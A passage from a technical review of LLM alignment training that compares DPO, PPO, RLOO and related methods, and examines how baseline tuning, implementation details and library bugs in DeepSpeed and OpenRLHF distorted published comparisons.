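It is therefore accurate to report that none of the variants beat DPO in these tests, but this does not show that they are equal to DPO. Li's estimate that the loss function is worth about one point is more precise than the data allow. Li also argues that tuning each variant would be unlikely to change the conclusion, given the size of the null result. But the test had so little power that its null result is weak evidence, and the mean scores of the 20 losses spanned 15.7 points.

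Tuning would also have been feasible. At about 20 minutes a run, trying 24 settings for each of the 20 losses would take 160 GPU-hours, compared with about 235 for the whole study.

### Seventeen algorithms with 27 settings each

Spangher and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, tested 27 configurations of every method, trying three values for each of three settings. Every method shared two of these settings, the learning rate and the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The third was specific to the method, and the team chose it after consulting the method's original developers. They repeated the search on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts with a reward model, the same task with a rule-based reward, and dialogue with a reward model.

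The final test measured win rates against the SFT model on 200 prompts, with a 7B model as judge. DPO won 69 percent of the time on both summaries and dialogue. REINFORCE with a baseline, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, scored the same (the "baseline" here is a reference value subtracted from the reward, not a method for comparison). GRPO, which compares several responses to one prompt, won 75 percent on summaries and 68 percent on dialogue. Each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the three methods are effectively tied.

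A method's ranking can depend heavily on the task. IPO won 69 percent on summaries but only 51 percent on dialogue, no better than the SFT model. Spangher and colleagues nevertheless list IPO among the consistently top-performing methods. In the Llama 8B experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, IPO matched DPO or slightly beat it. They searched values of IPO's $\beta$ from 0.0007 to 0.1, while the Google team tried only 0, 0.5 and 1.0. If $\beta$ means the same thing in both studies, the Google team tried no values in the range that Gorbatovski and colleagues searched.

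The learning rates raise a similar problem. The paper gives the best settings for 16 algorithms on the three tasks, 48 in all. Of these, 33 used 1e-7, the lowest rate in the search, and none used 1e-5, the highest, which made up a third of the grid. DPO did best at 1e-7 on all three tasks, so its true optimum may be lower.

Nine of the other best runs used a rate of 5e-7, which is not in the search the paper describes. The search must have gone beyond the stated grid for some methods, but the paper does not explain which ones or why. The paper also reports more than 3,500 runs, although 17 algorithms with 27 settings on three tasks come to only 1,377. Repeated seeds or earlier rounds of tuning could account for the difference. Without these details, readers can't confirm that every method had an equal budget, which was the main strength of the design.

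Even the number of algorithms varies. The abstract gives seventeen, the introduction lists sixteen, and the table of win rates has eighteen rows. The sixteen may be left over from *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, a workshop abstract that seems to describe an earlier stage of the same project.

### One name for several algorithms

Spangher and colleagues mention in their description of DPO that their implementation is online, whereas standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. This is reasonable for a comparison with reinforcement learning, since every method then learns from newly generated responses. But it makes the result poor evidence about offline DPO, the version most papers use as a baseline. The difference can be large. In Li's study at 1.5B parameters, the best online method scored 8.9 points higher than offline DPO on GSM8K.

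The paper's $\beta$ also differs from the usual one. The best value for DPO on both summarization tasks was zero, but in the loss that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, $\beta = 0$ makes every pair contribute $\log 2$ whatever the model does. Using these "best hyperparameters" in a standard DPO library would therefore leave the SFT model unchanged. The paper describes $\beta$ as a weight that keeps the model close to the SFT model, which suggests a separate penalty, but it gives no formula.

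The name ORPO can refer to at least three procedures: one-stage training from a pretrained model, the same loss applied to a model that has already had SFT, or the second term alone with a tunable $\beta$. In the tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the choice among them changed scores by about ten points. Li's ORPO keeps the SFT term and starts from a chat model, which is closest to the version that did worst in those tests, yet it had the highest mean of the 20 losses. The difference in tasks may explain this. Plain SFT was already the best offline method on GSM8K at that size, so an SFT term could help there but hurt in chat.

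A paper can leave unclear which method it tested. In the appendix to the first version of their paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues wrote that they applied length normalization wherever probabilities are involved. That would turn their DPO into length-normalized DPO, a different method that Ahrabian and colleagues tested. In the version published in 2026, they wrote that they normalized only where the original method did. The main scores are the same in both versions, so they seem to have changed the wording and not the experiments. The later wording is almost certainly correct, because their DPO did best at $\beta = 0.003$, while length-normalized DPO needed values of 1 or more in other studies. Still, a reader of the first version could have tried to reproduce the wrong baseline.

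### Identical settings are not equal tuning

The three studies differ in what they hold equal. Li mostly held the settings equal, Spangher and colleagues held the number of tries equal, and Gorbatovski and colleagues gave each method its own range of $\beta$. The best settings from the last study show why identical settings are the least fair of the three. These are the values for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Best learning rate | Best $\beta$ |
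|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1e-6 | 0.003 |
| IPO | 1e-6 | 0.001 |
| SimPO | 6e-7 (only rate tried) | 1.0 |
| ORPO | 5e-7 | 0.5 |
| APO-Zero | 3e-7 | 0.003 |
| NCA | 3e-7 | 0.0003 |
| Cal-DPO | 3e-7 | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | 7e-7 | 0.1 |

The best $\beta$ varies more than 3,000-fold between methods. Setting it to 0.1 for every method would give ASFT its best value and all the others a poor one, yet ASFT is the weakest of the eight when all are tuned. A shared learning rate does less harm but still favors some methods, because 1e-6 suits DPO and IPO and 3e-7 suits three of the pointwise methods.

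Other comparisons with fixed settings have the same problem. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested DPO and several variants on 13 benchmarks, starting from models with and without SFT. This breadth is useful, but Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the study kept $\beta$ fixed and covered a single model size. Any ranking from the study therefore applies to that value of $\beta$.

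The starting model also affects the comparison, even when all the methods share it. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the SFT model on 10 percent of the conversations, every method reached at least 95 percent of its usual score. With 5 percent or less, DPO and IPO did better than the rest, and at 3 percent the normally weak ASFT overtook both ORPO and SimPO. All of these runs used the settings that had worked best with the full SFT model, so the ranking may have changed because the methods need different amounts of SFT, or only because those settings no longer suited some of them.

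Giving each method its own search range is the best of the three approaches, but it does not guarantee good tuning. On Llama 8B, five of the seven methods whose learning rate the team varied did best at the highest or lowest rate in their range. On Qwen2.5-14B, seven of the eight did best at the lowest. In both cases, better rates may lie outside the ranges. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total, so a limited search is understandable. Still, a few runs beyond the edge for these methods would have been a better use of computing time than filling in the middle of the grid for the others.

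## Reproductions of PPO and the comparison with DPO

PPO did slightly worse than DPO in the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. In 2024, one team found PPO 30 points behind DPO on a dialogue task, while another team using the same dialogue dataset found PPO level with DPO or slightly ahead. All three teams called their baseline PPO, but that name leaves much of the setup unspecified.

### Why PPO is hard to specify

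DPO trains on a fixed set of responses. A PPO run produces its own training data as it goes, and three other networks affect what it learns from them. For each token $y_t$ in a response, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(f_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(f_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad f_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response so far and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the response. The clipping removes any benefit from raising or lowering a token's probability by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, usually 0.2, in one round of updates.

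$A_t$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than the value network predicted at that token. The reward model scores only the finished response, so PPO has to estimate how much each token contributed, and the parameter $\lambda$ controls how it does this. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO uses the response's final reward. At lower $\lambda$, it relies partly on the value network's predictions at later tokens, which makes the estimate less noisy but carries over any errors in those predictions.

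*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) lists 21 settings for its PPO runs and only four for DPO. Many other choices exist only in the code. The paper compares eight of these, such as how to initialize the value network and whether to rescale rewards, across its own implementation and four other open ones. No two implementations matched on all eight. All five shared only advantage normalization, which subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation.

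Even "batch size" is ambiguous, since it can mean the number of responses the policy generates before training on them or the number used in each update. When Ivison and colleagues collected 512 responses at a time instead of 64, but still used 64 per update, the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. The last updates in each round used responses from an earlier version of the policy. Other researchers report large gains from "large batches", but they increased both numbers.

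Results also depend on when training stops. *AlpacaFarm*, an early test bed for these methods, released a public PPO model trained for 20 steps. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) used PPO to train only a small set of added weights, and reports that the win rate was still rising at more than twice the equivalent point in training. The final difference was small, though, at 47.5 percent against 46.7.

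### Reproducing OpenAI's summarization model

OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts was one of the first successes of PPO with human feedback. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced that work from scratch with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They listed 25 details that they had to get right, some of which they found only in OpenAI's code or inferred from its released model. Four of these details show how much a short description of PPO can leave out.

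The first is to turn off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. PPO computes each token's probability once for the policy that wrote the response and again when it starts to update. The policy has not changed yet, so the ratio of the two probabilities, $f_t$, should be exactly 1. With dropout on, the probabilities differ at random, and the optimizer responds as if the policy had changed. The same noise makes the penalty for drifting from the reference policy unreliable. Huang and colleagues did not measure how turning off dropout affects win rates.

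Another detail is initializing the value network from the reward model. The network can then score finished responses from the start, instead of giving poor predictions, and therefore poor advantages, until it has learned. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this improves the first updates and reduces drift, but they did not test it themselves. Only two of the five implementations in Ivison and colleagues' comparison initialize the value network this way.

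Truncated answers also need a rule. The reward model learns to score a response at the marker that ends it, so the score is meaningless if the policy reaches the length limit (53 tokens here) without writing that marker. Huang and colleagues give such responses a fixed reward of −1, which also teaches the policy to finish on time. The severity of this penalty depends on the scale of the other rewards, and they had shifted the reward model so that human summaries score zero on average. Ivison and colleagues did not normalize rewards and used a much larger penalty, around −10. A team that copied either penalty without the matching choice about normalization could easily make it too weak or too strong.

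Of the four details, only reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, has a measured effect. It made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate. At equal lengths, the models with and without it did about equally well, so the lower win rate came mostly from the judge's preference for longer summaries. An optional line of code can therefore change a PPO baseline's win rate without making its summaries noticeably worse than others of the same length.

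The reproduction worked. The two larger models beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. In the original DPO paper, PPO won 57 percent of the time with a model of similar size and posts from the same source. The judge and the starting model were different, so the whole gap can't be credited to better code. But Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate for all three stages of training and did no search, which suggests that a correct PPO implementation does not always need much tuning.

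PPO can still fail by chance. With four seeds per model size, two of the four 1B runs produced summaries that ran words together without spaces. The judge preferred these to the human summaries less than 20 percent of the time. Yet the two runs had earned higher rewards in training than the others, even after the penalty for drift, so a team that chose its PPO baseline by reward would have picked one of the failed runs.

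Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models and used them as reward models, taking the response with the higher log-ratio in each pair as the preferred one. The DPO models were less accurate than ordinary reward models at all three sizes. But they were not tuned for the comparison and used the reward model's learning rate, 3e-6, which is three times the rate in the original DPO paper, so their lower accuracy might not reflect a weakness of DPO.

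### The argument for something simpler

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) proposed dropping most of PPO instead of fixing it. PPO's safeguards came from robotics and games, where a policy starts out random and one bad update can ruin it, whereas a language model after SFT is already good. In the paper's tests, the model put about 60 percent of its probability on a single next token. Clipping affected fewer than 5 percent of the terms in a batch, and turning it off did no harm.

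They favored REINFORCE, an older algorithm that treats the whole response as one action. It raises the probability of responses that earn more than some reference value and lowers the rest. In the version called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), the policy writes $k$ responses to a prompt, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the average of the others:

$$A_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j).$$

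If four responses earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first has an advantage of 2 − 0.67 = 1.33, where 0.67 is the mean reward of the other three. RLOO uses this mean instead of a value network's estimate, which saves memory and removes a possible source of error.

These are the win rates against human-written summaries and against the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue dataset, HH:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
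|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| "Vanilla" policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, PPO slightly beat DPO on summaries but lost by 30 points on dialogue with Llama. PPO's answers in the Llama dialogue runs averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. That is about one short sentence, which is rarely a helpful reply, so the PPO run seems to have gone wrong. The appendix lists only two learning rates tried for PPO and three for RLOO. All the reinforcement learning methods used 1e-6, the lowest rate tried, so a lower one might have been better. The appendix gives no separate learning rate or initialization for the value network.

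The method in the row labeled "vanilla" policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda$ set to 1 and without clipping or the probability ratio. It scored 52.3 on dialogue with Llama, 20 points more than PPO. In the team's own tests, clipping had made little difference, while lower values of $\lambda$ had steadily reduced the reward. So a large part of PPO's deficit probably came from the value of $\lambda$, which can be changed without abandoning PPO. Huang and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues got good results at $\lambda = 0.95$, but they had initialized the value network from the reward model, and the value network's predictions matter more when $\lambda$ is below 1.

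The case for RLOO as a practical method still holds. It beat PPO by ten points on summaries while using less memory, which is a good result even if a better PPO run would have narrowed the gap. Spangher and colleagues also found that a version of REINFORCE performed as well as their online DPO. But the claim in *Back to Basics* that PPO is the wrong tool is based partly on a PPO model that barely answered.

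### A case in which DPO goes wrong

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the Apertus sweeps, argued in favor of PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Their theoretical argument uses an example with only three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The preference data consist of one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second.

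Write $a$ and $b$ for the probabilities that the trained policy gives to the first and second responses. Their reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

At the start $a = b$ and the loss is $\log 2$. The loss falls to zero as $b$ approaches zero, whatever the value of $a$. The obvious solution, always giving the first response, therefore minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that gives the first response 10 percent of the time and the third 90 percent, although nobody ever rated the third. PPO cannot learn this second policy because its penalty depends on the policy's probability for each response divided by the reference policy's. The reference probability of the third response is zero, which makes the penalty infinite, so PPO always gives the first response.

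The example shows that DPO's loss allows a bad policy, but training may not find one, because DPO starts at the reference policy and takes a limited number of small steps. PPO's protection is also weaker in practice, because a real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference policy gives the third response a probability of 0.001 and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reward model overrates that response by 0.84 points relative to the first, and rates the second far below both, PPO's best policy will also choose it 90 percent of the time. PPO therefore protects against bad unrated responses only if the reward model scores them roughly correctly.

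In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, the DPO policy raised the probability of one response that the data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. In a larger test on a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, DPO produced safe answers only 55.4 percent of the time when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions. Extra SFT on the dataset's safe responses raised this to 71.8 percent, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8 percent. PPO reached 99.5 percent starting from the model trained on unrelated instructions. DPO's score thus depended heavily on the starting checkpoint and the data filtering, two details that a paper could easily leave out.

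### What changed PPO's scores on dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues then looked for what makes PPO work. They began with a version of an existing library, DeepSpeed-Chat, and added three things:

- Advantage normalization, which keeps the size of the updates steady. It matters most when rewards are large and uneven, as they were on the programming tasks, where a program earned 10 points for passing every test and none otherwise.
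- Large batches, which average each update over more responses. When few programs pass, a small batch may contain no successes at all.
- A moving-average reference model. The reference policy slowly follows the trained policy instead of staying frozen, so the penalty doesn't tie the policy to the SFT model for the whole run.

The table gives the average score from a separate reward model on the HH dialogues, and the share of introductory programming problems that a 34B model solved within five attempts. In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses, and a reward model or the problem's tests label them.

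| Method | Dialogue score | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| DPO | 0.611 | not run |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% |
| PPO before the additions | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| with advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| and large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| and a moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% |

On programming, PPO's ranking depends on the implementation. Without the three additions, PPO solves fewer than half as many problems as the SFT model and does much worse than iterative DPO, but with all three it beats both. Two papers could therefore have honestly reported opposite results for "PPO" on this benchmark. Advantage normalization alone accounts for 20 of the 26 points, and it is the step that all five implementations in Ivison and colleagues' list include, so the weakest version here may be worse than what most teams would have used.

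On dialogue, the three additions contributed only 0.012 of PPO's final lead of 0.107 over DPO. PPO's penalty for drift matters far more. When Xu and colleagues doubled the penalty's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2, PPO's score fell to 0.629, which would eliminate more than 80 percent of the lead.

PPO's lead over DPO also looks smaller under other measures. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five. Human raters preferred PPO's answers 45 percent of the time and DPO's 29 percent.

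DPO got less tuning this time. In the main experiments, its learning rate stayed at 1e-6 and its $\beta$ at 0.1, and only the batch size varied. In a separate test, values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 changed the dialogue score by no more than 0.014, so $\beta$ is probably not the problem within that range, but the learning rate might be. On CodeContest, a harder programming benchmark, the SFT model solved 15.2 percent of the problems and PPO 22.4 percent, while DPO solved none and wrote what the team describes as meaningless code. DPO may be unsuited to the task, or the run may have failed, but either way the zero doesn't measure how well DPO can do. The programming results are also weak evidence about human preferences, since PPO's reward came directly from running the programs. They are better treated as early evidence about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

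The dialogue results can be compared with those in *Back to Basics*. Both teams used the HH dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4 as the judge, and compared their models' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Ahmadian and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.9% wins | 55% wins, 21% ties |
| PPO | 32.0% wins | 57% wins, 21% ties |

The two teams' DPO results are close, but their PPO results are 25 points apart, about five times the standard error of a win rate on 100 prompts. Xu and colleagues started from Llama 2 and the other team from the original Llama, but a better starting model should have helped DPO too. The teams disagree about which method is better almost entirely because their PPO models differ. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, used a policy learning rate ten times higher than the other team's, and trained for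 five epochs instead of two. Neither paper shows which of these settings mattered most.

### Better data or a better algorithm

Ivison and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the Tülu 2 models, wanted to know whether the choice of algorithm was the main issue. One of them wrote in *RLHF roundup*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, that people in industry had been saying privately that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5 percent on average. The team wrote a new PPO implementation to find out.

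"Unpacking DPO and PPO" first compared datasets with the algorithm held fixed. Starting from the 13B Tülu 2 model after SFT, it ran DPO on 14 preference datasets and averaged the results over six categories of benchmarks. The SFT model scored 56.8. After DPO, the averages ranged from 51.5 with votes from the public site Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. The Arena model's average was low because it scored 58.1 on safety, compared with 91.8 for the SFT model. Its average over the other five categories was slightly higher than the SFT model's.

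Some of the 9.5-point range may be due to tuning. All the DPO runs used settings that the Zephyr team had found for another model, although the datasets ranged from 7,000 to 500,000 pairs. Data still clearly matters a great deal. Ivison and colleagues found that the labels mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses, whereas *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on the rejected ones.

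They then compared PPO with DPO on five of the datasets, using the same pairs for PPO's reward model as for DPO, with at most 60,908 pairs each:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO in every comparison, by an average of 0.7 points. If the methods were equally good, PPO would win every comparison one time in 32. According to Interconnects, moving from HH to the better UltraFeedback data while still using DPO raised the same kind of average by 2.9 points, more than twice the 1.2 points gained by then switching to PPO.

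PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its average gain of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, on which DPO had done unusually badly.

An average lead of 0.7 points is also close to the noise. Ivison and colleagues report no repeated seeds, but they give two scores for the same UltraFeedback PPO setup, 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in the first row of the batch size experiment. The reward model can shift the result by as much as the algorithm does. With UltraFeedback prompts, PPO's average ranged from 61.6 to 62.8 across four reward models, and the reward model that scored best on a dedicated benchmark produced the weakest policy.

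The difference in training time is harder to dismiss. PPO took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. At least nine DPO runs would have fit in the time used for one PPO model, but the comparison did not include the extra runs. If DPO's average score varied across settings with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of nine random settings would beat a typical one by about 0.7 points, which is PPO's whole lead. The gain might be smaller because the Zephyr settings were already reasonable.

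### Where the question stands

Later surveys mostly accept that PPO can outperform DPO. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) concludes that it can when carefully tuned, citing Xu et al. and Ivison et al. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the comparison nuanced and recommends PPO when the preference data have too little coverage and the budget allows for four to eight times the training cost.

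The second survey also shows how these results change as people repeat them. According to the survey, Ivison and colleagues showed that DPO can match PPO when the data are good, but in their table, PPO's lead on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, is tied for the largest. The survey also compares an 8 percent improvement from better data with 2.5 percent from PPO, but these are the largest gains in particular test categories, not average gains.

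PPO has become less common as a baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as the dominant choice for training models to reason. Like RLOO, GRPO has no value network, and according to Lambert the two differ mainly in how they apply the drift penalty and whether they clip. Training without a value network, as Ahmadian and colleagues advocated, has therefore caught on, whatever the faults of their PPO baseline. GRPO has also spread to preference training, where *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a new method on UltraFeedback and HH prompts. DPO remains in use for released models. *Jais 2* (2026) reports using it for a family of Arabic-centered models and names Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 as other models trained with it.

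Researchers who need a PPO baseline don't always run one. *DDO-RM* (2026) introduces a method that learns from a reward model and tests it against DPO, which doesn't use one. The paper says the clean comparison would be with PPO, using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), which deals with mathematics and medical questions rather than preferences, reverses the old imbalance by searching widely for good PPO settings on a small model and then using them as the starting point for GRPO and the other methods.

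DPO baselines can now vary as widely as PPO's once did. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 24.6 percent for DPO, trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the SimPO team's released preference data. The SimPO team had reported 47.5 percent for DPO in that setup. Differences in judging or sampling could explain some of the gap, but a new PPO model that scored 35 percent would beat one of these baselines and lose to the other, each by more than ten points.

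### Was the algorithm at fault?

PPO's poor early results against DPO mostly reflected particular implementations. On the HH dialogues, PPO was far behind DPO until a different team ran PPO and found the two level. On programming problems, PPO went from worst to best after three additions to its implementation. The summarization result in the original DPO paper may have been sound, but the paper gives too few of PPO's settings for anyone to check.

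The evidence that PPO beats DPO is weaker than it looks, at least for chat. Xu and colleagues did little to tune DPO, and the most careful comparison, by Ivison and colleagues, found PPO ahead by less than one point on average. According to Interconnects, Ivison's team had less success when it moved PPO from Llama 2 to other base models.

PPO itself was also part of the problem. It has more parts than DPO, and a mistake in any of them can ruin a run without an error message. Two of Huang and colleagues' four smallest models failed even with carefully checked code. A researcher who could afford only one run in 2023 had good reason to choose DPO. But that reason was cost and reliability, while the papers of the time presented their results as comparing the quality of the trained models.

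## Code audits: faults in training software that weakened baselines

A team can tune a baseline thoroughly, report every setting, and still get a poor score because of an error in the training library. The best-measured case comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, not from preference training. In April 2026, Alexis Limozin and colleagues reported that two software faults had lowered the baseline scores in several papers, and that the baseline beat the new methods once the faults were fixed.

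Limozin and colleagues examined five mixed-policy methods for teaching a model to reason: LUFFY, ReLIFT, SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT. In these methods, the model imitates expert solutions and learns from its own attempts in the same training run. The baseline was the standard two-stage recipe, which starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions from a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows, in which the model writes its own solutions and earns a reward for correct answers.

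### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a library for spreading training over many GPUs. It affected runs that used two common ways of saving memory.

Each update to a model needs a gradient, which specifies how to change every weight to lower the loss on a batch of examples. A batch of 64 long solutions may not fit in GPU memory, so the software uses gradient accumulation, which splits the batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each and adds them up. The total should equal the gradient computed on the whole batch at once.

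The other is offloading, in which DeepSpeed keeps the optimizer's data in the computer's main memory and runs the update on the CPU. The usual optimizer, AdamW, keeps a full-precision copy of each weight and two running averages, which together take about 84 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Suppose a run uses both, with a batch of 64 examples split into four micro-batches of 16:

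1. The GPU computes the gradient for the first micro-batch, and DeepSpeed copies it to main memory.
2. The GPU computes the gradient for the second. DeepSpeed should add it to the stored one, but the faulty code copies gradients only when its micro-batch counter is at zero, so the second gradient is lost.
3. The third gradient is lost in the same way.
4. After the fourth micro-batch, the optimizer updates the weights as if it had the gradient for all 64 examples.

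Accounts differ on what happens to the last micro-batch. DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, which repaired the fault, describes every gradient after the first as effectively dropped. Limozin and colleagues write that the intermediate gradients are dropped, which suggests that the last one is kept. Each update in the example would therefore reflect 16 of the 64 examples by the first account, or 32 by the second.

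The fault produces no error message. The software computes the loss before it drops the gradients, so the training log still shows a loss for every example. The logged size of the gradient is too small, but nobody would notice without a correct run for comparison. The damage likely comes from basing each update on only a fraction of the batch. Smaller gradients alone would do little harm, because AdamW divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients.

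The fault entered DeepSpeed in version 0.15.2, released in October 2024, through a change titled *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*. The change corrected an earlier error in the same code, which affected how the library counted micro-batches and copied gradients, so older versions were unreliable too. Someone commenting on the change pointed out the new fault, but it stayed in the library until version 0.19.0, about a year and a half later.

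### A mean of means

The second fault was in how OpenRLHF, a training library built on DeepSpeed, averaged the loss. In SFT every token has its own loss, and the loss for a batch should be the mean over all its tokens. OpenRLHF took the mean on each GPU and then averaged those means across GPUs, which is correct only if every GPU has the same number of tokens.

NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* illustrates the same problem with two micro-batches, one of 10 tokens and one of 6. Suppose the average loss per token is 1.0 in the first and 2.0 in the second. The two calculations then give

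$$\frac{10 \times 1.0 + 6 \times 2.0}{16} = 1.375 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.0 + 2.0}{2} = 1.5.$$

The first is the mean over all tokens, and the second is the mean of the micro-batch means. The second gives each token in the longer micro-batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the shorter one a weight of 1/12, when all 16 should have a weight of 1/16. The model therefore learns more from each token in a micro-batch with fewer tokens. Worked solutions vary a lot in length, so the weights can be much more uneven than this.

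This kind of mistake was already well known. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) had described a gradient accumulation fault that affected training runs in general, including multi-GPU runs.

### How much each fault cost

Limozin and colleagues repaired the faults one at a time and repeated the SFT run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also ran SFT in verl, a separate library that used PyTorch's own tools for distributed training instead of DeepSpeed. These are the average scores on mathematics benchmarks:

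| Software for SFT | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed, both faults present | 48.3 |
| Only the loss averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| Only the optimizer repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

Fixing the optimizer adds about five points, whether or not the loss averaging is also fixed. Fixing the loss averaging adds 0.6 to 0.8 points, a gain so small that it would need to be confirmed over several training seeds.

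The verl result shows that 54.0 is about what correct software should give, which is evidence that the team's two changes corrected faults rather than merely raising the score. DeepSpeed's test of its repair supports the same conclusion with a different control. With offloading on, the repaired version produced gradients in OpenRLHF that matched in size those from OpenRLHF with offloading off and those from verl, while the faulty version produced clearly smaller ones.

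### Why only the baselines suffered

If both sides of a comparison use the same faulty library, both may score lower, with little change in the gap between them. Here the new methods used RL code that contained neither fault, while the baseline used the faulty general-purpose SFT software. The RL stage of the standard recipe also started from this weakened SFT model.

The same weakness affected the SFT baselines in LUFFY and Prefix-RFT. LUFFY trained its baseline with OpenRLHF, and Prefix-RFT took its baselines from LUFFY. ReLIFT used Llama-Factory, which the DeepSpeed fault also affected, but did not release its exact configuration. HPT.said only that it "endeavored to follow previous works as closely as possible". Limozin and colleagues assume that ReLIFT and HPT had the same problem but could not confirm it.

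The SRFT paper under-tuned its SFT baseline, training it at a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used. With better settings for SFT, SRFT's margin over it shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1. More than two-thirds of the reported gain therefore came from the baseline's settings rather than a software fault, so an audit that looked only for bugs would have missed the problem.

### The corrected comparison

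With correct software, the standard recipe, SFT followed by RL, averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks after 500 RL steps. The best mixed-policy method, SRFT, averaged 53.2. SFT alone scored 52.2 in this comparison, so the standard recipe scored below SRFT without the RL stage.

The full run, SFT plus 500 steps of RL, also took about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations by the team's formula, roughly twice LUFFY's $6.65 \times 10^{19}$. A shorter run removes most of the concern about this extra compute. When Limozin and colleagues raised the RL learning rate fivefold and stopped after 50 steps, the total fell to $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ operations. That model still scored 55.6, which is 2.4 points above SRFT.

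The result is less clear outside mathematics. On three science and general-knowledge benchmarks, SRFT averaged 62.5 and the full standard recipe 59.9. The team describes its recipe as comparable or superior on these tests, which is true against most of the mixed-policy methods but not against SRFT.

On Llama-3.1-8B the gap in mathematics is far larger:

| Method | Average on five benchmarks | Source of the score |
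|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 43.7 | Limozin and colleagues |
| SFT only | 33.9 | Limozin and colleagues |
| HPT | 21.5 | HPT paper |
| Prefix-RFT | 17.0 | Prefix-RFT paper |
| SRFT | 16.2 | SRFT paper |
| ReLIFT | 15.6 | Limozin and colleagues |
| LUFFY | 14.4 | Limozin and colleagues |

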